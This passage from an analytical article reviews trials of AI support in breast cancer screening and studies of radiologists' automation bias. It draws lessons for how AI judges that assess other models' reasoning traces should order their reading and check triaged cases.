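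Most of the rise in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that AI support prevented misses. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 264 in the other, while about 82 and 93 women, respectively, had interval cancers, which appear before the next round. Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so it rises with every extra detection, even if no interval cancer is prevented. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been about 78.5%, so the extra detections alone account for roughly two-thirds of the gain.

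Most of the extra cancers, then, would probably not have surfaced within two years. A later screening might have found some of them, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the extra detections as a genuine benefit, because most of these cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow very slowly. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

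MASAI also can't show whether the gain came from the AI's marks or its triage. The marks may have drawn attention to faint cancers. Triage may have helped by itself, because it gathers cancers into a small group that radiologists know is high-risk, and readers miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

### PRAIM

The German study PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women in a programme where two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI labelled the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI rated as highly suspicious, a safety-net alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the verdict or keep it.

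In PRAIM, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, while the recall rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). But radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of mammograms may have differed from the start. The researchers could adjust only for known differences, so the size of the gain is less certain than in MASAI. However, PRAIM covers far more women and shows how radiologists used the AI in ordinary work.

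### Replacing one radiologist in ScreenTrustCAD

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, tested AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists and the AI assessed every mammogram, and the radiologists could not see the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a mammogram whose AI score passed a set threshold went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because all three readers assessed every mammogram, the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also reports the ratios for the two combinations that replace radiologists.

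| Who could send a mammogram to discussion | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| The AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04–1.11) |

Replacing one radiologist with AI did not reduce the number of cancers found. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI missed. Neither number includes cancers that all three missed, or any that were wrongly dismissed in the discussion.

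The label "the AI alone" is misleading, because the AI only selected which mammograms radiologists would discuss. A cancer that the AI alone had flagged counted as found only if the radiologists at the discussion agreed to recall the woman. The study therefore supports using AI as a reader when radiologists decide whom to recall from the cases it flags, but gives no estimate for a system without that review.

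### What EDITH can settle

The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on December 4 that Britain's National Health Service had begun recruiting for EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three procedures:

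1. Two human experts read each mammogram, as now.
2. One human expert reads it first, and the AI then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed.
3. The AI reads it first. One expert reads the mammogram if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two if it rates it as high. The experts can see the AI's rating.

In the third procedure, disagreements go to arbitration, and so does every mammogram the AI rates as very likely to show cancer. In all three procedures, at least two human experts make the final decision about cancer detection.

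The trial should be large enough to show clearly whether detection rises by one cancer per 1,000 women, which the researchers consider a meaningful gain. With about 220,000 women in each group and a detection rate near the 8.8 per 1,000 that Cooper and colleagues found in England, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.6 per 1,000, or slightly more because women at the same clinic resemble one another. The researchers will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000 women.

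Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random from the approved ones, so EDITH can show whether the benefit depends on the product. MASAI could not, because it tested only one. EDITH also records how reader behaviour varies with experience and with the length of a batch. Its groups are about four times as large as MASAI's, so its estimate of the effect on interval cancers should be about twice as precise. Recruitment runs until November 2028, and the follow-up for interval cancers lasts more than three years.

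EDITH will not isolate the effect of showing radiologists the AI's rating first. The second and third procedures differ both in what the human reader knows and in how many people read each mammogram, and the main analysis compares each only with standard reading. A group in which experts followed the triage rule without seeing the rating would have separated the two effects.

The Royal College of Radiologists warns in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that, whatever the result, the AI will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

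### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

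| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when given a wrong suggestion. The table may exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions. It does not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so part of each gap could come from correct suggestions helping them. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

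*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. With 30 readings per group and condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

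The AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the British screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would. Still, these misses may be more worrying than false marks, which at least give the reader something to check.

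Sometimes the reader sees the image correctly and follows the AI anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors in training assessed breast images alongside wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed their plan for the patient to fit the wrong estimate. A test that recorded only their categories would have missed these changes. An AI judge makes a similar mistake when it can read bar B as 55 but accepts a trace that puts it at 45.

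Warning people about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, reasoned less accurately about written cases when a language model's suggestions contained errors. Because every doctor had been trained, the trial can't show whether training reduced the effect. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and reject information because it comes from an algorithm, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion.

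### What this implies for the order of reading

The simplest protection is for the radiologist to record a reading before seeing the AI's, so that a wrong or missing mark cannot affect it. Such errors can still affect the discussion afterwards, so the first reading needs to stay on record.

Reading first has a drawback, since a correct mark can direct a radiologist to a cancer they would otherwise have overlooked. Whether marks do more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose marks lower a radiologist's sensitivity by 32 percentage points on cancers the AI misses, as in the eye-tracking study. If the AI marks 90% of cancers, the marks need to raise sensitivity on those cancers by only about 3.6 points to make up for the loss. If the AI marks 60%, the required gain is about 21 points. Automation bias is therefore compatible with the good results of MASAI, where radiologists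 saw the marks of an accurate system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support also raised detection in AI-STREAM, a Korean study of a programme with one reader per mammogram. Detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women without a significant change in recalls.

Under triage, a woman whose cancer the AI wrongly rates as low-risk loses her second reader, and the remaining reader may look less carefully after seeing the score. Studies that apply a triage rule to old mammograms cannot detect this change in reading. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe one such study from Norway, in which sending only high-risk examinations to a second, human reader could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The radiologists had read the mammograms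 without the AI's score, so the estimate leaves out any change in how they would read with it.

With a safety net, the radiologist commits to a reading before the AI points to a place worth a second look. This keeps much of the benefit of marks and avoids some of the harm. The second look can also use a different kind of image. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which researchers approached women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who took part to an MRI scan or no scan. An MRI can show a cancer that is invisible on the mammogram.

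An AI judge follows the same order if it reads the chart before it opens the trace. It can then use the trace to decide where to look again, without the trace having influenced its first reading.

### Limits on the comparison with AI judges

The AI systems in these trials are specialised image classifiers that return a score and some marks, whereas an AI judge assesses another model's written reasoning. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had no argument to read, so these results provide little evidence of how much influence a fluent explanation would add. The experiments also measured how people respond to AI, and an AI judge may respond more or less strongly to another model's reasoning.

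Screening is also a much narrower task than a general judge's, which makes it easier to recognise images that the AI can't handle. EDITH sends mammograms that its AI can't read, such as some of those from women with breast implants, to two human readers. A general judge often gets no signal that an image is beyond its ability.

Biopsies and cancer registries later reveal many screening errors, so researchers can set a triage threshold and learn years later whether it let cancers through. A developer who lets a judge skip a second check on "low-risk" traces won't find out which errors it missed unless people check a random sample of those traces against the images.

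A second reader may also help less with AI judges, because the gain depends on the two readers missing different things. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software used in MASAI correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, all in women whom radiologists had cleared. Bugaud's correlations suggest that the errors of vision-language models from different families overlap more, so a second model may add less to the first than the classifier in ScreenTrustCAD added to two radiologists.
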